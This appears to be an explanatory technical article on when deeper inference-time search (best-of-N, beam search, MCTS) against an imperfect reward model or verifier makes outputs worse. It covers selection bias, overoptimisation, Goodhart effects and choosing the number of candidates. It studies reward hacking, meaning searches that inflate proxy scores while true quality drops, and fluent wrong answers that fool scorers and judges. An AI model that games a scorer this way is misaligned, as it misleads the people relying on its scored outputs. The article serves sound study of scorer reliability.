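# When deeper inference-time search against a noisy reward model makes outputs worse

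## What is searched, what scores it, and what "worse" means

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over possible continuations. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers. Inference-time search uses this variation by generating several complete or partial answers, giving each a numerical score, and keeping whichever scores highest. The model that generates the text is the base model, and whatever assigns the scores is the scorer. Neither changes during the search, and all the extra computation is used on the current question.

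The search maximises the proxy score, which is the number the scorer gives. The user wants true quality, such as a correct answer, a useful summary, or a robot arm that puts the apple on the plate. Because scorers make mistakes, more search can raise the proxy score while the output gets worse. A single long chain of reasoning, which *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) classes as "internal" scaling, is a separate matter because no scorer chooses among alternatives.

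### Why draw many answers at all

The example used throughout is a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems that *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and sixteen people share them equally. How many does each person get? Beth bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies, which is 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 / 16 = 6.

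Repeated sampling means drawing several independent, complete answers from a model, and coverage is the share of problems for which at least one answer is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose a weak base model gets a problem right in one attempt out of five. Its chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts is 89%. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts.

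In that experiment, the software's own tests identified the successful repairs. A proof checker does the same for formal mathematics. For Beth's cookies, and for most things people ask of a language model, no such check is available when the model answers. Even if one of ten candidate answers is correct, a scorer is needed to choose among them.

### How a scorer learns to score

A reward model is typically a language model with an added output that returns one number for a whole answer. Its training data are comparisons: people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that an answer a with score r(a) beats an answer b with probability

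1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

and training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Only gaps matter here. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 2.3 means little on its own.

Where problems have known answers, one can train a verifier instead. Cobbe and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was right, and trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct. These labels count a solution as correct even when wrong reasoning leads to the right answer, as when a solution adds 4 batches to 2 dozen and gets the expected answer of 6.

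A process reward model rates each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, and collected 800,000 such labels on 12,000 problems. Selecting among many solutions with a model trained on these labels was more accurate than selecting with one trained only on final answers, and the advantage widened as the number of solutions grew.

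Human labels at that scale are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) computes labels automatically. A model generates several endings from each step of a solution (eight, in the paper's experiments). The step's "soft" label is the fraction of endings that reach the known answer. Its "hard" label, which the paper used for training, is 1 if any of them does. If one of eight endings from the faulty opening "4 × 12 = 48 cookies" repairs the slip and arrives at 6, the soft label is 0.125 but the hard label is 1, the same as for a flawless step. The method also needs problems with known answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes this restriction, together with the cost of human labels, as the main bottleneck for this kind of training.

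Human labels concern whether a step is correct, while labels from completed endings concern whether the base model is likely to finish correctly from that step. The second is closer to what a search needs.

Step ratings must also be combined into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the ratings, Wang and colleagues take the lowest, and Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, use the last. The choice can change which solution wins. A solution with ratings of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.98 beats one with 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 on the product (0.78 to 0.73) but loses on the minimum (0.80 to 0.90). So "the proxy score" always means the output of a scorer together with some rule for combining its ratings.

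### Three ways to search

Best-of-N, also known as reranking, is the simplest. The base model generates N complete answers, the scorer rates each, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. Here are four candidates for Beth's cookies, with invented scores:

| Draw | Working | Answer | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 | 3 | 0.93 |
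| 3 | 2 × 12 = 24; 24 × 4 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 dozen; 6 × 12 = 72; 72 ÷ 16 | 4.5 | 0.40 |

Two of the four draws are correct, so coverage is satisfied, but best-of-4 returns the wrong answer, 3. Stopping after the first draw would have returned the correct answer, 6. Snell and colleagues use a weighted variant that adds up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer. The total is 1.79 for 6 and 0.93 for 3, so this variant returns the correct answer. Published "best-of-N" results may use either rule.

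Beam search scores answers before they are finished. In Snell and colleagues' version, the base model generates N candidate first steps, and the search keeps the N/M with the highest scores. The model then generates M continuations of each, giving N candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end. With N = 4 and M = 2, the four first steps might be the openings in the table. If the scorer rates "4 × 12 = 48" and "4 + 2 = 6 dozen" highest, the search discards both sound openings. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that once a search has discarded every beginning of a correct solution, no later computation recovers it. Best-of-N avoids this risk because it finishes every candidate before comparing them, but it uses as much computation on hopeless openings as on good ones.

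Lookahead search modifies beam search. Before deciding whether to keep a step, the system generates up to k further steps from it and uses the score at the end of that extension instead of the step's own score. Ordinary beam search is the case k = 0.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) came out of computer Go. It builds a tree of partial solutions over many rounds, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, set out the four phases of a round. Selection walks down from the question to a promising unfinished point. Expansion adds new steps there. Simulation plays the solution forward to obtain a reward, or a learned scorer supplies one directly. Backpropagation then updates the averages of every step along the path. The selection phase commonly uses the UCT rule, which picks the step a with the largest value of

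Q(a) + c √(ln n / n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average reward of rounds that passed through a, n(a) is the number of those rounds, n is the number of visits to the point above, and c is a constant. Suppose that after ten rounds the opening "8 dozen" has seven visits and an average of 0.8, while "48 cookies" has three visits and an average of 0.6. With c = 1 the values are 1.37 and 1.48. The next round goes to the worse-looking opening, because the search has tried it less. Unlike a beam, this procedure can return to a neglected branch.

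In a board game, the search tree includes an opponent's moves, so programs traditionally combine values by minimax, taking the maximum at one player's turns and the minimum at the other's. The example of Beth's cookies has no opponent, and Wei and colleagues note that MCTS for language models is a single-agent search.

### "More search" can mean three things

Width is the number of alternatives the search compares, which is N in best-of-N and the number of candidates at each step in beam search. Depth is the number of steps the search looks ahead before it applies the scorer. The number of simulations is the number of rounds MCTS runs. Each of these can be changed independently. For mathematical problems, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists typical MCTS settings of 16 to 128 simulations and, separately, depths of 8 to 20 steps. A beam search that follows a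 solution through twenty steps is long but has no depth in this sense, because it scores each step without looking ahead.

Researchers count search width differently. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, give each of k beams k continuations, so a beam width of 4 means that 16 candidates compete at every step. For a beam search that keeps 8 paths out of 64 candidates, Snell and colleagues would report a budget of 64. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, would report a sample size of 8, because they count the paths that run to completion. A turning point reported at 16 by one group may therefore reflect a very different amount of search from one reported at 16 by another.

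### Three meanings of "worse"

True quality can fall outright as the search grows, which is called a true reversal. Cobbe and colleagues saw an early example on GSM8K. With a verifier choosing the answer, accuracy rose until there were about 400 candidates per problem and then declined. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent case from robotics. The system draws N candidate movements for a robot arm and executes the one that a deliberately flawed simulator rates highest. On the hardest tasks near a simulated human hand, safe completions fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75.

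That result deserves some caution, because each figure comes from 50 trials, so the fall is a difference of six, and Khattar and colleagues chose to display this group because it shows the effect strongly. Over all 60 of their tasks and all their simulator faults, safe completions rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75. A perfect simulator would have brought them to 49.8%. Safe completions can evidently rise on average while falling on particular tasks.

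A second complaint is that guided search improves more slowly than plain repeated sampling and ends up behind it. Yu and colleagues report this for beam search on mathematics problems. With one finished solution per problem, search guided by a process reward model had over 20 percentage points more coverage on GSM8K than a single unguided attempt. With 32 solutions, it was about 5 points behind repeated sampling on GSM8K and about 38 points behind on the hardest level of MATH, a more difficult collection. The comparison favored beam search because it counted only the paths the search kept, although the search generated eight candidate steps for each one.

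This finding shows a serious problem with the scorer, which was discarding correct beginnings. But a method can fall behind another method while still improving. Coverage is also useful to a user only if they can reliably find the correct answer among the 32, and a user who could do that would not need the scorer. Much of the published evidence that "search hurts" is comparative in this way, which readers can notice only by checking the vertical axis. The same paper can report both a lag behind another method and a reversal, where a method's own results get worse. When Yu and colleagues held the number of kept paths fixed and enlarged the pool of candidates, coverage fell in some settings. Snell and colleagues found that beam search dropped below best-of-N overall at large budgets, which is a lag, and that its own accuracy on the easier questions declined as the budget grew, which is a reversal.

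Finally, true quality can stall while search uses more and more compute. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on MATH from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the draws, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Accuracy after selection by majority vote or a reward model rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. On the 128 problems tested, that is roughly one more correct answer from a hundred times as many samples.

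A stall is a reason to spend less money on search, and a lag is a reason to consider a different method. Only a reversal means that a smaller search with the same scorer would have given better answers on average. The cookie table, where the second draw displaced a correct answer, shows one unlucky selection, which can occur even while search is helping overall.

### The two curves and the decision

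Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted the curves that most later work refers to. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of a human to supply the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these as proxy scorers in best-of-N, with up to 60,000 candidates. As the amount of search increases, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises more slowly, peaks and then falls.

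In best-of-N, the rise of the upper curve is not evidence of anything, because the highest of 101 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 100. Only the lower curve is informative, and in this experiment it also comes from a model, so it shows how one scorer differs from another and not directly how either differs from people's judgements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since repeated the set-up with newer models and up to 8,192 candidates. The paper gives a strict definition of overoptimisation as the region where a higher proxy score lowers true reward, but it also uses the word more loosely for performance that only levels off.

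Not every search reaches such a region. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that best-of-N reverses on some datasets but not on others, and the scorer matters at least as much as the data. Dalal and colleagues ran the same beam search on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two scorers. Widening the beam from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points when the score was the model's own confidence in its text, and raised it by 6.2 points when the scorer was a process reward model.

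Unlike these experimenters, someone about to run a search usually sees only the upper curve. The scorer and the budget are already set, and they have to decide how much of the budget to use. For the confidence score in Dalal and colleagues' experiment, the best choice was not to search at all.

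## Which scoring errors can make reranking worse

The shape of the lower curve depends on the kind of mistakes the scorer makes. In best-of-N, most mistakes only make the search less efficient. Others, which may affect only one answer in a hundred, make a large search worse than no search.

### Selection bias

A candidate's proxy score is its true quality plus an error. Even if the errors average zero across all candidates, the winner's error averages above zero, because a candidate wins partly through high quality and partly through a high error. The winner's error tends to increase with the number of candidates. The resulting overestimate of the winner's quality is called selection bias.

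Suppose the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The bias is largest when all N candidates are equally good, because the winner is then simply the candidate with the largest error. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[max]) ≤ E[e^(t·max)] ≤ N·e^(t²σ²/2),

where max is the largest of the N errors and E denotes an average. The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second replaces the largest of N positive terms by their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals

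σ√(2 ln N).

This bound is close to the true value for very large N, but at N = 100 and σ = 1 it gives 3.03, compared with an exact value of 2.51. If the candidates differ in quality, the winner's error is still no larger than the largest error among them, so the bound holds and the bias is smaller. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general version by Russo and Zou, σ√(2I), where I measures how strongly the choice depends on the errors. The value of I is zero when the choice ignores the scores, and it cannot exceed ln N.

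Now suppose true quality also varies, and that quality and error each follow the standard normal distribution. They contribute equally to the variation in scores, so any candidate's score is, on average, half quality and half error.

| N | Average top score | Winner's average true quality | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
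| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Here, enlarging the search always improves the answer, even though the proxy score increasingly overstates the winner's quality. Any noisy scorer produces this widening gap between proxy score and true quality, so the gap is not evidence that more search makes the answer worse.

### Noise that never bends the curve

The table shows steady improvement because the errors are independent of true quality and their density f is log-concave, meaning that log f is a concave function. Normal, exponential and uniform densities are all log-concave. The improvement does not depend on quality being normally distributed.

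If the scoring error has a log-concave density f, the average true quality of candidates with a score s′ is at least as high as that of candidates with a lower score s. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate with score s has true quality v is proportional to p(v)·f(s − v), where p(v) describes how common quality v is among the base model's answers. Moving from s to s′ multiplies the weight on v by f(s′ − v)/f(s − v), which never decreases as v increases because f is log-concave. (For normal errors with variance σ², this ratio is a constant times e^(v(s′ − s)/σ²).) The higher score therefore shifts weight from worse answers towards better ones.

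Drawing one more candidate cannot lower the top score, and expected quality never falls as the top score rises. So best-of-(N+1) is on average at least as good as best-of-N.

This argument holds for almost any p(v), so it covers essays whose quality varies by degree as well as answers that are simply right or wrong. It also holds for any size of σ. A scorer with very large errors of this kind wastes most of the computation, but it never makes the answer worse on average.

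Exponentially distributed scoring errors can make further search pointless. In the simplest case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), the errors have this distribution and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let f be the probability density of the errors. For any two scores s and s′ above 1, the ratio f(s′ − v)/f(s − v) is the same for every quality v, so the higher score carries no further information about quality. If the average error is 0.2, expected quality levels off at 0.81, compared with 0.5 for an answer picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep a top-scoring fraction of the candidates instead of the single best, but best-of-N levels off at the same quality.

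### The quality-given-score curve

The proof used the properties of the errors only to show that average true quality rises with the score. The quality-given-score curve gives the average true quality at each score, and for best-of-N it determines whether reranking makes outputs worse, whatever form the errors take.

It helps to measure scores by rank. Let x be the fraction of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score lower, so that x = 0.99 marks the start of the top 1%, and let q(x) be the average true quality at that rank. The winner of N draws ranks below x only if all N candidates do, which has probability x^N. The winner's rank therefore has density N·x^(N−1), and the average quality of best-of-N is

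Q(N) = ∫ q(x)·N·x^(N−1) dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

Integrating by parts gives the value of one more candidate:

Q(N+1) − Q(N) = ∫ q′(x)·x^N·(1 − x) dx.

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of the quality-given-score curve. The weight x^N·(1 − x) is largest at x = N/(N+1). With 9 candidates, whether drawing a tenth helps depends mostly on the slope around the 90th percentile of scores, and with 99 candidates, the slope around the 99th matters most. Once the search is large enough, adding candidates lowers quality if the curve turns down at the top and raises it if the curve is still rising there.

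The part of the curve that turns down can be tiny. Suppose the base model solves the problem of Beth's cookies 30% of the time. Another 69% of its answers are plainly wrong, and the scorer ranks them below every right one. The remaining 1% multiply four by twelve in a fluent paragraph that the scorer ranks above everything else. Best-of-N returns the right answer if no candidate comes from that 1% and at least one is right, so its accuracy is

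0.99^N − 0.69^N.

The second row below reduces the misleading answers to 0.1% and makes the other 0.9% plainly wrong.

| Share of wrong answers ranked first | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 16 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 88% | 85% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 96% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Making the scorer's mistake ten times rarer raises peak accuracy from 88% to 98%, but moves the peak only from about N = 10 to about N = 16. The peak moves so little because the plainly wrong answers stop mattering after ten or fifteen draws in either case. The collapse takes ten times as many draws to arrive, because it depends on how long it takes for a misleading answer to turn up. The position of the peak is therefore a poor guide to how good a scorer is.

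*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version for scores sorted into bins. Each bin contributes the probability that the highest of N scores falls there, multiplied by the fraction of that bin's answers that are correct, and accuracy is the sum of these contributions. As N grows, accuracy approaches the fraction of correct answers in the highest bin that any answer reaches. In the cookie example, that fraction is zero.

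The same paper shows how much the harm depends on returning the highest-scoring candidate. Suppose the system instead uses the scorer only to accept or reject candidates, then returns a random accepted one. If each draw is both correct and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s, the success rate for a single problem is (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N), counting it as a failure if nothing passes. This rate never falls as N grows. If 30% of draws are right answers, 1% are misleading ones, and the scorer accepts only these, accuracy is 94% at N = 10 and 97% at N = 100. With the same scoring errors, best-of-N accuracy drops to 37% at N = 100, because best-of-N selects a misleading answer whenever one is drawn.

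Common summary statistics can miss this danger. For example, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a verifier, from 105,840 samples on 210 questions. The verifier's scores on wrong answers were widely spread, which the paper attributes to "uncertainty-induced random diffusion rather than systematic high-score misjudgment". If that is right, the scorer is noisy but fairly safe. A scorer with the same AUROC and normally distributed errors of equal spread on right and wrong answers would pick a right answer about nine times in ten at N = 100. But in the cookie example, accuracy collapses even though the AUROC is 0.69/0.70, or about 0.99. The two scorers differ in which answers make up their top-scoring 1%, and this has almost no effect on the AUROC because it averages over all pairs.

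Pooling answers to different prompts can also make a scorer look better at ranking than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software faults, Iyengar found that a task's average score correlated at 0.59 with how often models solved it. Because easier tasks tend to get higher scores, a pooled curve can rise even where the scorer cannot rank the answers to any single task. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the relevant AUROC is the 0.75 measured within tasks, not the 0.79 measured across them.

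### Heavy-tailed errors

Under a log-concave error distribution, the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially fast. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Log-normal and power-law distributions are examples. When the sum of a heavy-tailed quantity and a light-tailed one is very large, the heavy-tailed quantity is almost always the reason. So if the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, an answer with a very high proxy score usually has ordinary quality and an extreme error.

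Suppose again that quality lies between 0 and 1, but the error density is proportional to x^−3.5. A score of 2 could come from a perfect answer with an error of 1 or from a worthless answer with an error of 2. An error of 1 is 2^3.5, or about 11, times as likely as an error of 2, so the score is strong evidence of quality. At a score of 11, the errors are 10 and 11 and the ratio is only 1.4. At a score of 101, the ratio is 1.04, and the score is almost no evidence of quality. For this kind of error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that score and quality become negatively correlated among the very top scorers. In their calculations, average quality rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls sharply and ends where it would be without any selection.

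*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives its name to that last outcome, in which the proxy score grows without limit while true quality is no better than the base model's. Several theorems support the idea, but they concern different procedures. Some are about training, where an algorithm changes the model itself. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the old one's, is meant to keep those changes modest.

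| Result | Procedure | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, Theorems 1–3 | Training with a KL penalty | With heavy-tailed errors, there are models with arbitrarily high proxy scores, almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality |
| Kwa and colleagues, Theorem 4 | Training with a KL penalty | With light-tailed, independent errors, quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens |
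| Kwa and colleagues, Theorems 5 and 6 | Keeping answers above a score threshold | Quality returns to average if independent errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, and grows without limit if their tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Theorems 1–5 | Keeping a top-scoring fraction | The correlation between score and quality at the top depends on both tails |
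| Zhang and colleagues, Theorem 5.2 | Training with a limit on Rényi divergence, which is stricter than KL | The proxy score cannot rise without limit |
| Zhang and colleagues, Theorem 5.3 | Best-of-N | The proxy score rises at most at a slow, known rate |

The threshold and top-fraction results also hold for best-of-N in the limit of large N. The density N·x^(N−1) increases with x, so it is a weighted average of uniform densities, each covering some top fraction of the scores. The quality of best-of-N is therefore the same weighted average of the qualities of these top fractions, and the weight moves to smaller fractions as N grows. The training theorems do not apply to best-of-N, because they show that certain bad models exist without showing that training would find them, and best-of-N cannot be adjusted in a comparable way to place a little probability on exactly the most extreme outputs.

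Kwa and colleagues also tested best-of-N directly on synthetic data. They drew quality from one distribution and independent errors from another, varied N from 1 to 65,536, and repeated each selection 100 times. With normally distributed errors, the quality of the selected sample rose throughout. They also paired three moderately heavy-tailed error distributions with each of two quality distributions. In five of these six combinations, quality began to fall around N = 100 to 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked at about the largest N tested. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite, selection never improved quality.

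Except in the Lévy case, the errors had half the standard deviation of quality, so score and quality had a correlation of 0.89. A scorer can therefore correlate strongly with true quality across all answers and still produce a reversal within a few hundred draws. Correlation also doesn't determine how strict selection must be before the reversal occurs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb by which a correlation of 0.99 would make it unwise to select more strictly than the top 14%, roughly best-of-7, but the rule is of little use without knowledge of both tails. In their own example with power laws for both quality and error, the reversal does not occur until selection reaches about one answer in four million. If quality has the heavier tail, the correlation at the top approaches 1.

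Theorem 5.3 of Zhang and colleagues is the only theorem in the table that was originally about best-of-N, and it is easy to read too much into it. It covers scores whose absolute value exceeds t with probability at most 2·e^(−(t/K)^θ), for some constants K and θ. A θ of 2 corresponds to a normal distribution, and values below 1 permit heavy tails. The winner's average proxy score then grows at most in proportion to (ln N)^(1/θ). Between N = 10 and N = 1,000, this quantity rises by a factor of 1.7 if θ is 2 and by a factor of 9 if θ is ½. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart.

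The bound keeps the proxy score from exploding, but it gives no assurance about true quality. If quality is normal and the errors have a tail of e^(−√t), so that θ is ½, the theorem applies, but so does Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues, which implies that the winner's true quality falls back to the average of the base model's answers. The bound does not cover power-law or log-normal errors, which include all the heavy-tailed errors in the synthetic experiment, because their tails are too heavy for any θ.

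### Errors that depend on the answer

Heavy tails may not cause the problem in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal. Results on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were less clear, though still compatible with light tails. A sample of 16,000 texts provides little evidence about scores rarer than one in 16,000, but searches seldom reach scores that rare.

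Blaming heavy tails is also conceptually difficult because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If an increasing function squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1, the scores become bounded but the same candidate wins. A verifier that outputs probabilities is therefore no safer in reranking for having a maximum score of 1, although in training a bounded reward does prevent the catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues describe. "Heavy-tailed" is a useful description of an error only once a scale is chosen, whereas the quality-given-score curve, measured by rank, is the same on every scale.

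If reward models' errors are light-tailed, independent noise cannot easily explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, since the features that inflate an answer's score may also make it a bad answer. They also allow that the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier-tailed errors than the public ones.

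Dependence between error and quality can make reranking worse even when the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example where quality is standard normal. The scorer rates answers perfectly if their quality is outside the range −1 to 1, and adds normal errors with mean zero and variance 4 to the rest. Some mediocre answers therefore score much higher than they deserve. Average quality is 0.91 among answers that score 1.75, but only 0.29 among answers that score 4, a level that about one answer in 55 exceeds. At still higher scores, average quality rises slowly towards 1. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but better answers within the mediocre range are more likely to reach a given high score.) If the errors were normal and independent of quality, average quality would grow without bound as scores rose.

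El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the scoring errors have mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but a heavier tail for worse answers. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the selected answers falls without bound. Reranking can therefore make outputs worse even when the scorer is unbiased and its error variance is constant.

Measurements of language models used as judges suggest that such errors are common. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. These errors depend more on the answer than on the judge. Drawing more candidates therefore produces more of these convincing wrong answers, and switching judges often leaves them at the top of the ranking.

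### How many times can the curve turn?

A theorem about the overall shape of the lower curve would be valuable because measuring true quality is expensive. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues state one for best-of-N and some related methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Theorem 1). According to the theorem, if true quality is bounded, average quality either moves in only one direction as search increases or has exactly one turning point. They then distinguish four regimes by the slope of the quality-given-score curve at its two ends.

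| Slope at the lowest scores | Slope at the highest scores | Regime | Predicted effect of more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Monotonic improvement | Quality rises throughout |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | Quality rises, then falls |
| Down | Up | Reward "grokking" | Quality falls, then rises |
| Down | Down | Immediate decline | Quality falls throughout |

As stated, the theorem is false. Let true quality at score rank x be a constant plus

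0.3183x − 0.6030x² + 0.3333x³.

This is bounded, and a suitable constant makes it positive everywhere. The average of x^k for the winner of N draws is N/(N + k), so the quality of best-of-N is the same constant plus

0.3183·N/(N+1) − 0.6030·N/(N+2) + 0.3333·N/(N+3).

This sum is 0.0415 at N = 1, 0.0440 at N = 2, 0.0428 at N = 6 and 0.0476 at N = 100. Quality rises until N = 2, loses about half of that gain by N = 6, and then keeps rising. The differences are small, but quality changes direction twice. The slope is upward at both ends of the score scale, which puts the example in the regime of monotonic improvement despite the drop.

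The proof has a gap. It multiplies true quality by the factor 1/N + ln x, which changes sign once as x increases, and then applies a classical theorem on functions with a single sign change. That theorem requires the function to stay fixed as N varies, but this factor depends on N.

A corrected version holds if true quality turns at most once along the score scale. Suppose q rises up to some rank x₀ and falls beyond it. In the formula for the value of one more candidate, raising N by one multiplies the contribution at each rank x by x. The positive contributions come from ranks below x₀, so they shrink faster than the negative ones, which come from ranks above it. Once the total is negative it stays negative, so Q(N) has at most one peak. This argument doesn't cover the cubic example, whose quality turns twice, at ranks of about 0.39 and 0.82. Slides for the paper's presentation at NeurIPS,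 a machine-learning conference, still state the result informally as at most one extremum.

Even with the correction, the regimes describe a search in which N can start near zero, but a real search starts at N = 1. If the curve rises only over the lowest few per cent of scores and then falls, quality declines from the second candidate on, even though the slopes at the curve's two ends place it in the "reward hacking" regime.

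Curves can turn more than once without contrived polynomials. Suppose that 30% of answers are right and that the scorer ranks right answers above wrong ones, but also gives a large bonus to a layout used by 1% of each group. This error is independent of quality, but it is not log-concave. The scorer now ranks answers, from lowest to highest, as wrong, right, wrong with the bonus, and right with the bonus. Accuracy rises to 91% at N = 11, falls to 58% near N = 170, and recovers to 95% at N = 1,000.

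El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar pattern in numerical calculations with log-normal errors, where quality rose, fell, and then rose higher than before. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, quality must eventually return to the average, because Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues covers this case.

The condition matters when choosing N because Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for finding the best N solves for the point where the gain from further search is zero. If the quality-given-score curve turns only once, there is at most one such point. The layout example has two, near N = 11 and N = 170, and the second is the worst choice between 5 and 1,000.

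## How many candidates to draw

The quality-given-score curve determines the best N, but someone about to run a search rarely has it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound the quality that best-of-N can lose using only two numbers, a measure of how often the base model produces good answers and the scorer's average error. Minimising the bound gives a formula for N.

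### Two losses that pull in opposite directions

For a single prompt, true quality and the proxy score are both assumed to range from 0 to R. The scorer's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between the two over the base model's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer with ε = 0.1 could be off by 0.1 on every answer, or exactly right on 99% of answers and off by 1 on the other 1%.

The coverage coefficient, C, compares the base model with a target, a distribution of answers one would be happy to draw from. Each answer has a ratio, its probability under the target divided by its probability under the base model, and C is the average of this ratio over answers drawn from the target. If the target consists of the base model's own correct answers in their usual proportions, and the base model is correct with probability p, every ratio is 1/p, so C = 1/p. A coefficient of 10 then means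 that one in ten draws from the base model is correct. The coefficient is different from coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, and a high coefficient is bad.

By Theorem 3.1 of the paper, best-of-N falls short of the target's average quality by at most a constant times

R·C·ln(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

once N exceeds a constant multiple of C·ln(R/ε).

The first term is the loss from drawing too few candidates. If the ratio were known for every candidate, accepting each one with probability proportional to its ratio would imitate a draw from the target. With N candidates, this works except for answers whose ratio exceeds roughly N/ln(R/ε), which the base model produces too rarely. The ratio averages C over the target, so these answers make up at most a fraction C·ln(R/ε)/N of the target, and missing one lowers the reward by at most R.

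The second term is the loss from the scorer's errors. Best-of-N can return a particular answer only if it is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N times the answer's probability under the base model. The scorer's mean squared error on the winner is therefore at most N·ε², and its average absolute error is at most √N·ε. The same bounds apply to the candidate that imitates the target. The winner's proxy score is at least as high as that candidate's, so the winner's true quality can be lower only because of the scorer's errors on the two.

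To find the best N, write A for R·C·ln(R/ε). The derivative of A/N + ε√N is −A/N² + ε/(2√N), which is zero at N = (2A/ε)^(2/3). Without the constant factor, the best N is of order

(R·C·ln(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3).

With C = 10 and R = 1, the number of candidates to draw is about 38 when the scorer's error ε is 0.1 and about 277 when it is 0.01, so reducing the error tenfold raises the number about sevenfold.

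These figures show how the best N scales but don't predict its value, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. Restoring the factor of 2 from the derivative changes them from 38 and 277 to 60 and 439. If the theorem's constant is 1, the bound for ε = 0.1 and N = 38 is 1.22, which is more than the whole range of quality and so rules nothing out. For ε = 0.01 and N = 277, the bound is 0.33.

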